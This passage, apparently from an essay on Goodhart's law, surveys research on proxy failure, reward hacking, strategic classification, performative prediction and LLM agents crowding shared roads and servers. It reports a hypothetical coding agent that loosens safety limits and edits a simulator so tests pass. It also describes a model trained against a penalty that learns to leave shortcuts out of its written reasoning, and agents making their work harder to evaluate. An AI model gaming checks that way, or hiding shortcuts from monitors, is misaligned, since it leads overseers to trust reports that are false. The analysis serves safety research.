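Proxy failure is more dangerous when an agent can bring about a wide range of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only the outcome and not the actions that lead to it. Such an objective lets a developer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the choice of method entirely to the agent. In the paper's example, an electricity company gives a coding agent the objective of keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

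Marklund and his colleagues' theorem relies on a contrast between two agents that don't know what their designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world. A robot like this falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. The second understands the world thoroughly and maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it is likely to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers set a safety threshold between the two agents' results and call any result below it catastrophic.

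They then ask how much information a proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. The minimum is:

bits of information ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. D measures the distance between the threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective yields about 0.001 (including an allowance for its variability), D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

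That is a lot of information about preferences, but a modern data centre could handle it. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive figure by assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer. They treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe, and suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, the designer would have to specify millions or billions of them.

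The theorem also assumes that preferences about different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. The paper acknowledges this limitation and offers a second theorem, in which the agent generalizes perfectly within each group of similar outcomes. The minimum can remain just as high, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the second theorem still assumes that preferences about different groups are independent, whereas a person's dislike of blackouts extends to a vast range of otherwise unrelated futures. A proxy that captured such general preferences might need far less information, and neither theorem rules this out.

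Two further assumptions limit how directly the result applies to current systems. The first is that the designer permanently fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the second is that the agent then finds the best possible policy for that proxy. A model that trains for a limited time and then runs with fixed parameters may not find that policy. The paper leaves open when such models are safe.

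A companion result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, covers weaker agents. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will make the agent do better than an uninformed one. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. This is the same initial improvement seen in the reward-model experiments before performance fell. The theorem guarantees that a useful level of pressure exists but does not show how to find it or how large the benefit will be.

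### Effort that no score rewards

A proxy can also do damage without any extreme outcome, simply by leaving something out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when workers divide their effort among several tasks, rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this multitask model to AI systems. In their version, the quality of a result has several parts, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide. The number λ, between 0 and 1, says how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. The weight the agent gives to each part is:

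measured part: λr + (1 − λ)w
unmeasured part: (1 − λ)w

Here w is what the part is really worth to the designer and r is what the evaluation pays for it.

Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests and keeping the code easy to maintain, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer gives both a weight of 1, so the ideal split is 50 and 50. The evaluation gives passing tests a weight of 0.8 and doesn't measure maintainability. The agent's weight on each goal is (1 − λ) times the designer's weight plus λ times the evaluation's. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so its best split is 76 and 24, and total quality is 4% below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, maintenance gets less than 2 units, and total quality is 21% below the ideal.

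Wang and Huang prove that when returns to effort diminish and the evaluation misses at least one part of quality, an unmeasured part never gets more effort than it should, and the overall result is always worse than the ideal. They use their model to explain sycophancy, where a language model tells users what they want to hear. If human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing falsehood, the reward model will reward pleasing the user too much.

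Some of the paper's further claims are weaker. It states that a measured part of the task gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less weight than it is worth. In the example, the evaluation gives passing tests a weight of 0.8 when it is worth 1, yet passing tests gets 76 units of effort when it should get 50. The effort a part gets depends on how the agent's weight on it compares with its weight on the other parts.

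Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain more tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who writes five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This is a good reason to expect evaluation coverage to fall as tools are added, but their model does not support their conclusion that the distortion must increase without bound. With many equally valuable parts and the other numbers from the first example, the loss is 4% when the evaluation covers half the parts and 2% when it covers a tenth. Measuring very little diverts little effort, and they assume that the remaining effort follows the designer's wishes.

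In what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, an agent only shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers. They conjecture that beyond some level of capability, the agent will also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, which they call the Campbell regime. They have no complete proof that such a threshold exists.

### A penalty on written reasoning

An indicator can lose accuracy even when the agent has no such plan. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning on 30 of them. Its developers then train it with a penalty for each shortcut mentioned in its reasoning. Afterwards it mentions shortcuts on only 10 tasks, which looks like a two-thirds reduction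 in shortcuts.

Before the penalty, mentioning shortcuts was a useful proxy for taking them. A penalty on the text can reduce mentions because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it writes about fewer of the ones it takes. Training can reinforce either change, since both reduce the penalty. The developers could not tell from the reasoning alone whether the model now takes shortcuts on only 20 tasks or still takes them on all 40. A police department's clearance rate is just as ambiguous when officers can leave unsolved complaints off the books. Officers do this knowingly, but the training process can produce omissions without any intention to hide anything.

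The reasoning was informative at first because little had depended on it, which is also why Campbell trusted the Chicago census over the vote count. Avoiding an explicit penalty removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but some can remain. If developers repeatedly discard model versions whose reasoning mentions shortcuts and keep those whose reasoning looks clean, they are still selecting on the same proxy, though more slowly.

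## What changes when another optimizer responds

The faulty grader that gave 100 points to one program in a thousand did little harm at a cutoff of 2 only because the bug was rare. If people write the programs and hear about the bug, one in ten might trigger it on purpose. With the same grader and cutoff, about 120 of every 1,000 programs would then pass, 100 of them because of the bug, and the average quality of passing programs would fall from 2.3 to 0.4. When other optimizers respond to a measure, the size and frequency of its errors depend on what those optimizers want and how easily they can act.

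### Whose goal has failed

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent optimization failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some settings harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Manheim says this happens when the agent's objective stops matching its goal, or when the relation it has learned between its actions, its metric and its goal changes. It can happen without malice and without the whole system breaking down.

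A fair game of chess is hard to classify. The loser can beat other opponents, and its own moves led to the defeat, so the first part of the definition seems to cover every loss. The added condition excludes some of them. Suppose a chess program judges positions by counting the pieces on each side, which works well against most opponents. An opponent who knows this can offer it pieces in positions where taking them loses the game. The count then misleads the program because of what the opponent chose, so this is a multi-agent failure. If the count is as reliable as in any other game and the opponent wins by calculating further ahead, the loss is not a multi-agent failure. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a strong opponent will often reach positions that the program misjudges, even if the opponent doesn't know how the program judges them.

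The definition excludes harm to bystanders. If two delivery firms' routing programs send all their vans down the same quiet street, the residents lose sleep, but not because of anything they did, and both firms still deliver on time.

When sellers' pricing programs all settle on high prices, every seller's profit rises, so the sellers have not failed either. The buyers lose, but paying the going price may still be the best they can do. The definition applies only if somebody was relying on a proxy. For example, a competition authority might treat a large number of sellers in a market as a sign of low prices. With these pricing programs, it could no longer infer anything about prices from that number, and would fail to step in where it should.

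So the definition does not specify whose goal has failed. The same high prices can be a success for the sellers and a failure for the authority, while the buyers, who suffer most, do not count as having failed. Anyone applying the definition first has to say which agent they mean and what its G and M are.

Manheim sorts these failures into five modes. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state where their proxies fail, though none could do so alone. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash and all do worse than they could. In adversarial optimization, an opponent selects states in which the victim's metric is misleading. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. In goal co-option, the opponent directly changes the victim's reward, labels or outputs.

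He calls this list "conceptually complete", but warns that his examples mostly involve two parties and that larger groups may fail in more specific ways. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he wanted the modes to cover every case without overlapping, but was unsure whether they did either. They do seem to overlap, because one of his examples, in which an attacker exploits a quirk in the victim's metric, counts as goal co-option in the draft and as adversarial optimization in the published paper.

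### Two parties selecting from the same states

That example comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who named it after Campbell's law. Imagine a research funder that scores proposals. The score depends on scientific merit, which is the regulator's goal G_R, and on how polished the writing is, X:

M_R = G_R + X

A company that sells laboratory equipment wants the funded projects to use its machines. Its goal, G_A, is how much of its equipment a proposal would use, compared with the average. Suppose the company runs a workshop that every proposal has to pass through on its way to the funder, and chooses which ones to let through by its own metric:

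M_A = G_A × X

Let G_R, G_A and X be independent, each following the standard normal curve, and let the company keep only the proposals for which M_A is positive. It then keeps polished proposals that use more of its equipment than average and rough ones that use less, and it discards the other half. This looks pointless, because the two groups cancel out and average equipment use among the survivors is still zero. But the funder goes on to pick proposals with high scores, and these tend to be polished. Among proposals that score 2, X is positive 92% of the time. The polished survivors use on average 0.80 more equipment than normal and the rough ones 0.80 less, so the expected equipment use of a proposal that scores 2 is:

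0.80 × (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.67

Without the company's filter it would be 0. Manheim calls this kind of metric "purely parasitic", since it does nothing for the agent until the regulator makes its own selection. (Manheim and Garrabrant let X have any average, but the agent's goal and metric are uncorrelated at the start only if that average is zero.)

The funder is no worse off, because the company keeps half of the proposals at every level of polish and ignores merit. A proposal that scores 2 therefore still has an expected merit of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the agent's selection makes the regulator's metric less useful, but this mild filter does not.

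A stricter cutoff increases the variance of X among the proposals the company keeps. Suppose it keeps only those for which M_A is at least 1, about one in ten. A proposal with X close to zero hardly ever reaches that cutoff, so most of the proposals it keeps are either very polished or very rough, and the variance of X among them rises from 1 to about 2.3. Since X is the error in the funder's score, the effect is the same as making a job interview noisier.

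| What the company keeps | Share of proposals kept | Expected G_A at a score of 2 | Expected G_R at a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| M_A above 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 1 |
| M_A of 1 or more | 10% | 1.3 | 0.5 |

An agent hijacks a metric when the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent's goal. It degrades the metric when it makes a high score a worse guide to the regulator's goal. The mild filter hijacks the metric without degrading it, and the strict filter does both. An agent could also degrade a metric without hijacking it, for instance by adding random errors to everyone's score.

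Only degradation is a Goodhart effect, so under the mild filter the funder has failed in Manheim's sense only if it also cares which machines the projects use, as real regulators often would. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant assumes that the two parties are naturally opposed because they depend on common resources. If the company's machines are overpriced, for example, the extra money comes out of the research budget.

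The company could do better by keeping the half of the proposals that use its equipment most, which would give it 0.80 at every score. The parasitic metric makes more sense for an agent with something to hide. After the mild filter, merit, polish and equipment use each have the same spread as before, so an auditor would notice something odd only by comparing polish with equipment use.

### Paying for the metric

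The equipment company had its own aim from the start. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent a new aim by rewarding the metric:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it, leaving more cobras than before. The story is historically doubtful, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe the episode only as "supposed", but it illustrates the problem well. The authorities assumed that every dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild, which was reasonable while nobody had a motive to breed them. If hunters bring in 100 wild cobras and breeders bring in 900 more, M is 1,000 but the wild population has fallen by only 100.

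This is a normal cobra effect, in which the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant. The contractors in Texarkana did this when they taught pupils the answers to test questions.

In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. Suppose a firm pays a recruiter according to the interview scores of the candidates it sends. The recruiter can interview ten times as many people and send only the highest scorers, without coaching anyone or altering a score. The firm gets better candidates than before, but a candidate who scores 4 still has an expected ability of 2. The gap between score and expected ability grows as the recruiter interviews more people, and the firm pays for that gap because the recruiter's fee depends on the score.

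Manheim (2019) treats incentives, including those behind collusion, as able to create or worsen any of the five failure modes he lists. He does not list cobra effects as a separate mode.

### Publishing a rule that people can game

A regulator that expects people to respond can allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy large numbers of books and leave them unread. The paper models the problem as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, here a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their own data at a cost before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a change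 that secures acceptance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data.

Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every family that starts with 51 or more will reach it. If it publishes a cutoff of 149, a family with 100 books will buy 49 more, while a family with 99 would need 50 and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule and many families have gamed it. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target, is false in this case. However, families that start with 100 to 148 books have to buy books they won't read to get places the school wanted to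 give them anyway.

This works only if the school knows what gaming costs each family. If each book costs some families 0.02 instead of 0.04, those families can go from 50 books to 149, and no single cutoff treats everyone correctly.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, which roughly means that the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the end point and a value for the starting point. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the cost estimates were substantially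 wrong.

Charles Goodhart returned to the subject almost fifty years after his remark. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting an outcome, such as how reliably a borrower will repay, when the people it covers all want a high prediction. Suppose the formula adds 2 points for each unit of a feature, and exaggerating the feature by *a* units costs a person 2*a*². Each person does best by exaggerating by half a unit, which raises the prediction by 1 and costs 0.5. If the statistician ignores this, the formula overestimates everyone by 1, an error that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. A statistician who foresees the exaggeration can keep the predictions as accurate as before by subtracting 1 from each.

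Nobody now gains by exaggerating, but anyone who stopped would lose a point and save only 0.5, so everyone continues. In this case the regulator gets what it wants and the agents don't. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who ignores these wasted costs gives the features more weight than a planner who counted the costs would.

The correction is this simple because everyone faces the same known costs of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in a related model by Frankel and Kartik, differences between people make the bias impossible to eliminate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) presents a method that estimates these costs from data and is meant to work even when the rule is fully public. According to Hennessy and Goodhart, the method's developers also tried it in a real-world experiment.

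### Models that change their own data

Manheim deliberately leaves one kind of feedback out of his list. If a program predicts more crime in one district, the police patrol it more and find more crime there. The program then learns from those records, which seem to confirm its prediction, although nobody in the district was trying to influence the program.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of cases where deploying a model changes the data it will be used on. Strategic classification is a special case. The theory uses a single rule, the distribution map, to give the data that would result from deploying any particular model, without describing each person's motives.

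A model is stable if no other model would have lower error on the data it produces, so retraining it on that data gives back the same model. A model is optimal if its error on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's error on the data that other model would produce.

A bank can illustrate the difference, with numbers that fit a coin-tossing example in the paper. Its borrowers fall into two equal groups, which would repay 70% and 30% of the time if forecasts had no effect. But the bank charges less interest to people it expects to repay, which makes repaying easier, and more to the others. Suppose that for every 5 points a forecast lies above or below 50%, the true repayment rate moves 1 point in the same direction. The bank first forecasts 70% and 30%, and observes 74% and 26%. It retrains on these figures and observes 74.8% and 25.2%. After a few more rounds, its forecasts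 settle at 75% and 25%, which match the observed rates, so the model is stable.

The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%. The true repayment rates are then 77% and 23%, so the forecasts are wrong for both groups. The average squared error still falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because repayment has become easier to predict. The forecasts are optimal only on the proxy, since the bank gets a better accuracy score by pushing the weaker group further into default.

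Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how much the data move for a given change in the model. The constant γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one for the current data, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the model change. Under this condition, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before. The bank's forecast for the stronger group rose by 4 points, then by 0.8, then by 0.16. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that retraining loses this guarantee if the error function is too flat or too uneven, or if the data respond too strongly.

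A sharp cutoff can mean that no stable model exists. Imagine a school that forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating and tutors those at 50% or less. Suppose every pupil graduates with tutoring and fails without it. A forecast of 0% leads to tutoring, so everyone graduates and the retrained forecast is 100%. The next year there is no tutoring, everyone fails, the forecast returns to 0%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Real responses are less extreme, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools that the chance of graduating does jump at such a cutoff.

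When retraining does converge, it may converge to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show this with a model that has a single parameter, θ, and the following error, where z is the data and lower is better:

error = −θz + θ²/2

Suppose the data respond so that z = 0.75θ. For any given z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The condition for convergence holds because ε is 0.75 and γ and β are both 1. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but increases the actual error once the data have responded. That error is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches its maximum of 0.

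### Recent results on retraining

Several papers from 2026 study responses too strong to meet the original condition. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that even when the response is only slightly too strong, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. There is probably no efficient way to find a stable model in general.

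Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, learning methods whose average error ends up about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The models such an algorithm produces over time form a stable mixture, no matter how people respond. The result also holds when several predictors influence the same data.

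In the school example, the forecasts settle if the school retrains on all past years instead of only the latest. They run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, approaching 50%, and pupils graduate in every second year. The forecasts are right on average, but half the pupils fail because they had no tutoring. Forecasting 0% every year would have been as wrong as possible, yet every pupil would have graduated. The theorem guarantees a forecaster that retraining would no longer change, which is much weaker than guaranteeing a good outcome for the people it makes forecasts about.

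Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. With illustrative numbers:

watch time = quality + 3 × predicted watch time

If the first prediction for a video of quality 4 is 0, retraining raises it to 4, then 16, then 52, and it keeps growing. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty divides each new estimate by 7, the predictions settle at 1 for this video and 0.5 for a video of quality 2. These are much too low, since people watch the better video for 7, but they put the videos in the right order. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty achieves this however strong the feedback is.

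The correct ranking depends on promotion affecting every video equally. If promotion has its full effect on a video of quality 3 and none on a video of quality 4, the predictions settle at 0.75 and 0.57, respectively, and the worse video ranks first. Hardt allows for such uneven effects and notes that the stable point need not align with the signal. Recovering the signal may also be the wrong goal, because the part of watch time that does not depend on the model could come from the appeal of a misleading title.

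Many analyses also assume that the predictor observes everyone's outcome, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that using only these observed cases can misdirect retraining and undermine the guarantee that it converges.

The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This suits a large population of loan applicants who each adjust their forms, but a competitor that learns from every round may respond differently the second time. Farina and Perdomo relax the assumption by extending their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

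### Is "adversarial" one kind of failure?

Garrabrant's original taxonomy classed most of these cases together as adversarial Goodhart. When someone optimizes a proxy, others gain a reason to tie their goals to it, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is far broader than the others. It also points out that Garrabrant defines it by the agents involved but defines noise and extremal failures by their statistics. Categories defined in different terms are hard to keep separate, and hard to prove complete as a set.

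The critique partly withdraws its complaint about definitions, on the grounds that Goodhart's law may be too varied for any single formalism, but still argues for dividing the category further. In one of its examples, executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses depended on reported earnings, inflated their earnings statements and made decisions that favoured the short term over long-run profit. The critique questions whether deceiving the principal belongs with other incentive failures. Campbell's two laws already separate the two problems, since the false statements corrupt the indicator and the short-term decisions corrupt the business.

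The word "adversarial" is misleading because it suggests hostility. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind the original law, but the British banks that bid up deposit rates in the early 1970s were competing with one another for business, not trying to undermine the Bank of England's statistics.

The objection is right that "adversarial" does not belong in the same list as noise, extremal and causal failure. Those three terms describe how the relation between M and G breaks, while "adversarial" describes who broke it and why. A complete account of a failure needs both. The unread books are a causal failure, because parents raise the metric without changing what it stood for. The equipment company's strict filter makes noise worse. A person who exploits a grading bug uses an extremal failure, and Garrabrant notes that adversaries will often do this, because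 a few states with extreme scores are easier to manipulate than all states. These examples fit Manheim's view that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures with a different cause.

The cause still matters because it affects which remedies work. A farmer who learns that the harvest peaks at five bags of fertilizer can stop at five, and the soil will not respond to that decision. When a school raises its cutoff from 100 books to 149, families buy more books. The new cutoff works only because the school anticipated those purchases when choosing it, and it will stop working if books become cheaper.

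## Harm that no agent causes alone

Parents who buy books to get a child into a school know they are gaming a rule, but agents can also spoil a measure without knowing that anyone else affects it. In accidental steering, the first of Manheim's five modes, agents cause a failure that none could cause alone, and at least one does not anticipate what the others will do. This can happen even when all the agents want the same thing.

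### A limit that no agent can see

Manheim gives two models. In group overoptimization, each agent can push a metric up by some amount, and beyond a value a the metric starts to work against the goal:

G = M when M ≤ a
G = a − M when M > a

No agent can move M as far as a alone, but together they can move it past a. Let a be 10, and suppose three agents share the metric and can each raise it by 4. If two of them act, M and G both reach 8. If the third also acts, M rises to 12 and G drops to −2. An agent that watches M has some warning, because it could not have raised M to 12 alone.

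The catastrophic threshold model removes that warning. Each agent i now has its own metric, x_i, and sees nobody else's. The goal depends on the total:

G = a + total when total ≤ T
G = a − total when total > T

Here a is only a starting value, say 20, and T is the limit, say 10. Three agents each raise their own metric one unit at a time.

| Each agent's metric | Total | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
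| 1 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 29 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |

Up to the fourth step, every agent sees the goal rise by 3 for each unit it adds, though only 1 of those 3 points comes from its own action. Extrapolating the trend gives 32 for the next step, but the result is 8. As with any change of regime, data from below the threshold contain no sign of it. Testing each agent alone would not have helped either, because an agent's safe limit depends on the other agents' levels, which it cannot see. It could go to 10 without harm if the other two were at zero, but only to 2 if they were each at 4.

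The agents would also struggle to work out afterwards what had happened. If one steps back from 4 to 3 while the others stay at 4, the total is 11 and G rises only from 8 to 9, which suggests that its behaviour hardly matters. It would have to step back to 2 to discover that G returns to 30.

Manheim gives the example of fleets fishing in several regions. Each fleet can see the fish in its own region, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes some level, and then recovers very slowly. If the fleets knew about one another and kept fishing to avoid losing out, this would be a coordination failure instead.

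### The $23.7 million book

Alongside the threshold model, Manheim mentions a pricing episode on Amazon that the biologist Michael Eisen described at the time in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

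Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. After n rounds:

price = starting price × (0.9983 × 1.270589)^n

The product in the brackets is about 1.268, so both prices grew by 27% a day. At that rate, bordeebook's price takes eight days to rise from the $3.5 million that Eisen saw early on to the peak of $23.7 million on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. From there, the two rules would bring bordeebook's price back to its peak in 51 days.

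Both rules made some sense. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it needed a markup to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere. Each seller used its price relative to the other's as a proxy for a good price, and each hit its target every day.

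The episode fits the definition of accidental steering. If profnath's price had stayed at $106.23, bordeebook's would have stayed at $134.97, so neither rule could have produced the spiral alone. But the episode does not fit the threshold model, because the rules raise prices by the same percentage at $100 as at $1 million. As Eisen points out, the spiral only required two factors whose product was greater than 1. Since profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have sent prices upwards, and a smaller one would have sent them slowly towards zero. That boundary depends on the two factors and not on the price, so neither seller could cross it by raising its price.

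The sellers' goal has a threshold, because at some price the last willing buyer gives up. This threshold marks where the proxy stopped working, but it doesn't explain why prices kept rising past it. The difference between a threshold and a feedback loop affects how to prevent such a failure. The three agents in the threshold model stop at a total of 12 if each stops at 4, and a somewhat lower limit on each would have kept them safe. In a feedback loop, small steps only delay the result. The booksellers lacked what Eisen called "a built-in sanity check". If profnath had refused to charge more than $1,000, bordeebook could never have gone above $1,271.

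### Similar agents and a shared signal

The booksellers followed different rules. Many agents following the same rule can overload something without any feedback between them, because they respond to the same information in the same way.

Two identical roads make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that when n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80 × n/N minutes. If p is the share of drivers on one of the roads, the average trip takes:

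average minutes = 60 + 160 × (p − 0.5)²

If 50 drivers each choose a road by tossing their own coin, the average travel time is 60.8 minutes. If they all follow a single toss, it is 100 minutes. Each driver takes each road half the time in both cases, so studying one driver's choices wouldn't distinguish the two groups. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two drivers' choices raises the average for 50 drivers to 64.7 minutes. With 5,000 drivers, the imbalance from independent tosses almost disappears, but the average with that correlation is still 64 minutes.

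Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran this game with 50 agents built on one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. The agents could not communicate. Each saw the roads it had chosen and its travel times for the past five days, plus a daily message sent to all agents. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 60 days each time.

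| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With no message, almost everyone left the slow road each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road day after day, apparently because they expected the others to rush to the nearly empty one. When 47 agents are on one road, their trip takes 95 minutes, and any one of them could cut their own trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. All ten groups remained stuck in this pattern even when the runs were extended to 100 days.

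The agents used the forecast to judge congestion, and their response made the forecast wrong. No single agent did much harm, since one driver changes a road's travel time by only 1.6 minutes.

The effect varies by model. The warning also steered agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the recommended road, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes, and no group got stuck. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced its average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when it received the tip without the warning.

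Sending different messages to identical agents shortened the average trip. When all 20 agents in a group received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes. It took 65 minutes when five of the 20 received the tip and warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. About 70% of agents who see the travel times pick the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who see the warning, so a group in which roughly 30% receive the warning splits about evenly between the roads.

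### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20 for a bonus that grew as their trips got shorter. Their trips averaged 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the tip and warning, the same average as if they had chosen by coin toss. As a group they followed the tip about half the time, but individuals differed widely, and many consistently followed or avoided it. Nearly all the warned GPT agents avoided it. The variety in people's responses may have kept the human groups balanced, although the experiment did not isolate its effect, and the people played at a different time and with different incentives from the agents.

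Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning, and the people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The table includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
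| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

People noticed the empty road and, with 15 agents in the group, chose it 91% of the time. This improved the group average, but the average hid a large difference between agents and people. With ten agents, the group did as well as 20 people would have, yet the agents' trips were nearly ten minutes longer than the people's. If these agents were driving for clients, the clients' longer trips would be making other drivers' trips shorter. In Manheim's terms, only the agents have failed, and a regulator that tracked only the average would not detect the failure.

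### Nine agents and two servers

A later experiment gave agents correct information, whereas the warning in the road game was a doubtful forecast that could be blamed for the outcome. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 16 agents, each with one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down at first and then recovered, with room for six, but the status report was two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable.

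The outdated report was a problem in itself. In a test where the agents had so far used only B, they chose A in none of 1,152 decisions when they were not told that it might recover. Telling them that A could recover and giving them a more detailed report led Claude Haiku 5.5 to try A in 99% of its decisions and GPT-6 Luna in 58%.

The researchers then gave agents proof of the recovery. Nine agents remained, with one round to go, and all of them saw a record of a successful request to A. The number of jobs they could complete was:

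jobs completed = the smaller of (requests to A, 6) + the smaller of (requests to B, 2)

If all nine requests go to A, only six succeed, whereas sending seven to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a two-in-three chance of success at A but is certain to succeed at B. This resembles Manheim's threshold model with a limit of six and nine agents who each add 1, except that exceeding the limit here wastes only the surplus requests.

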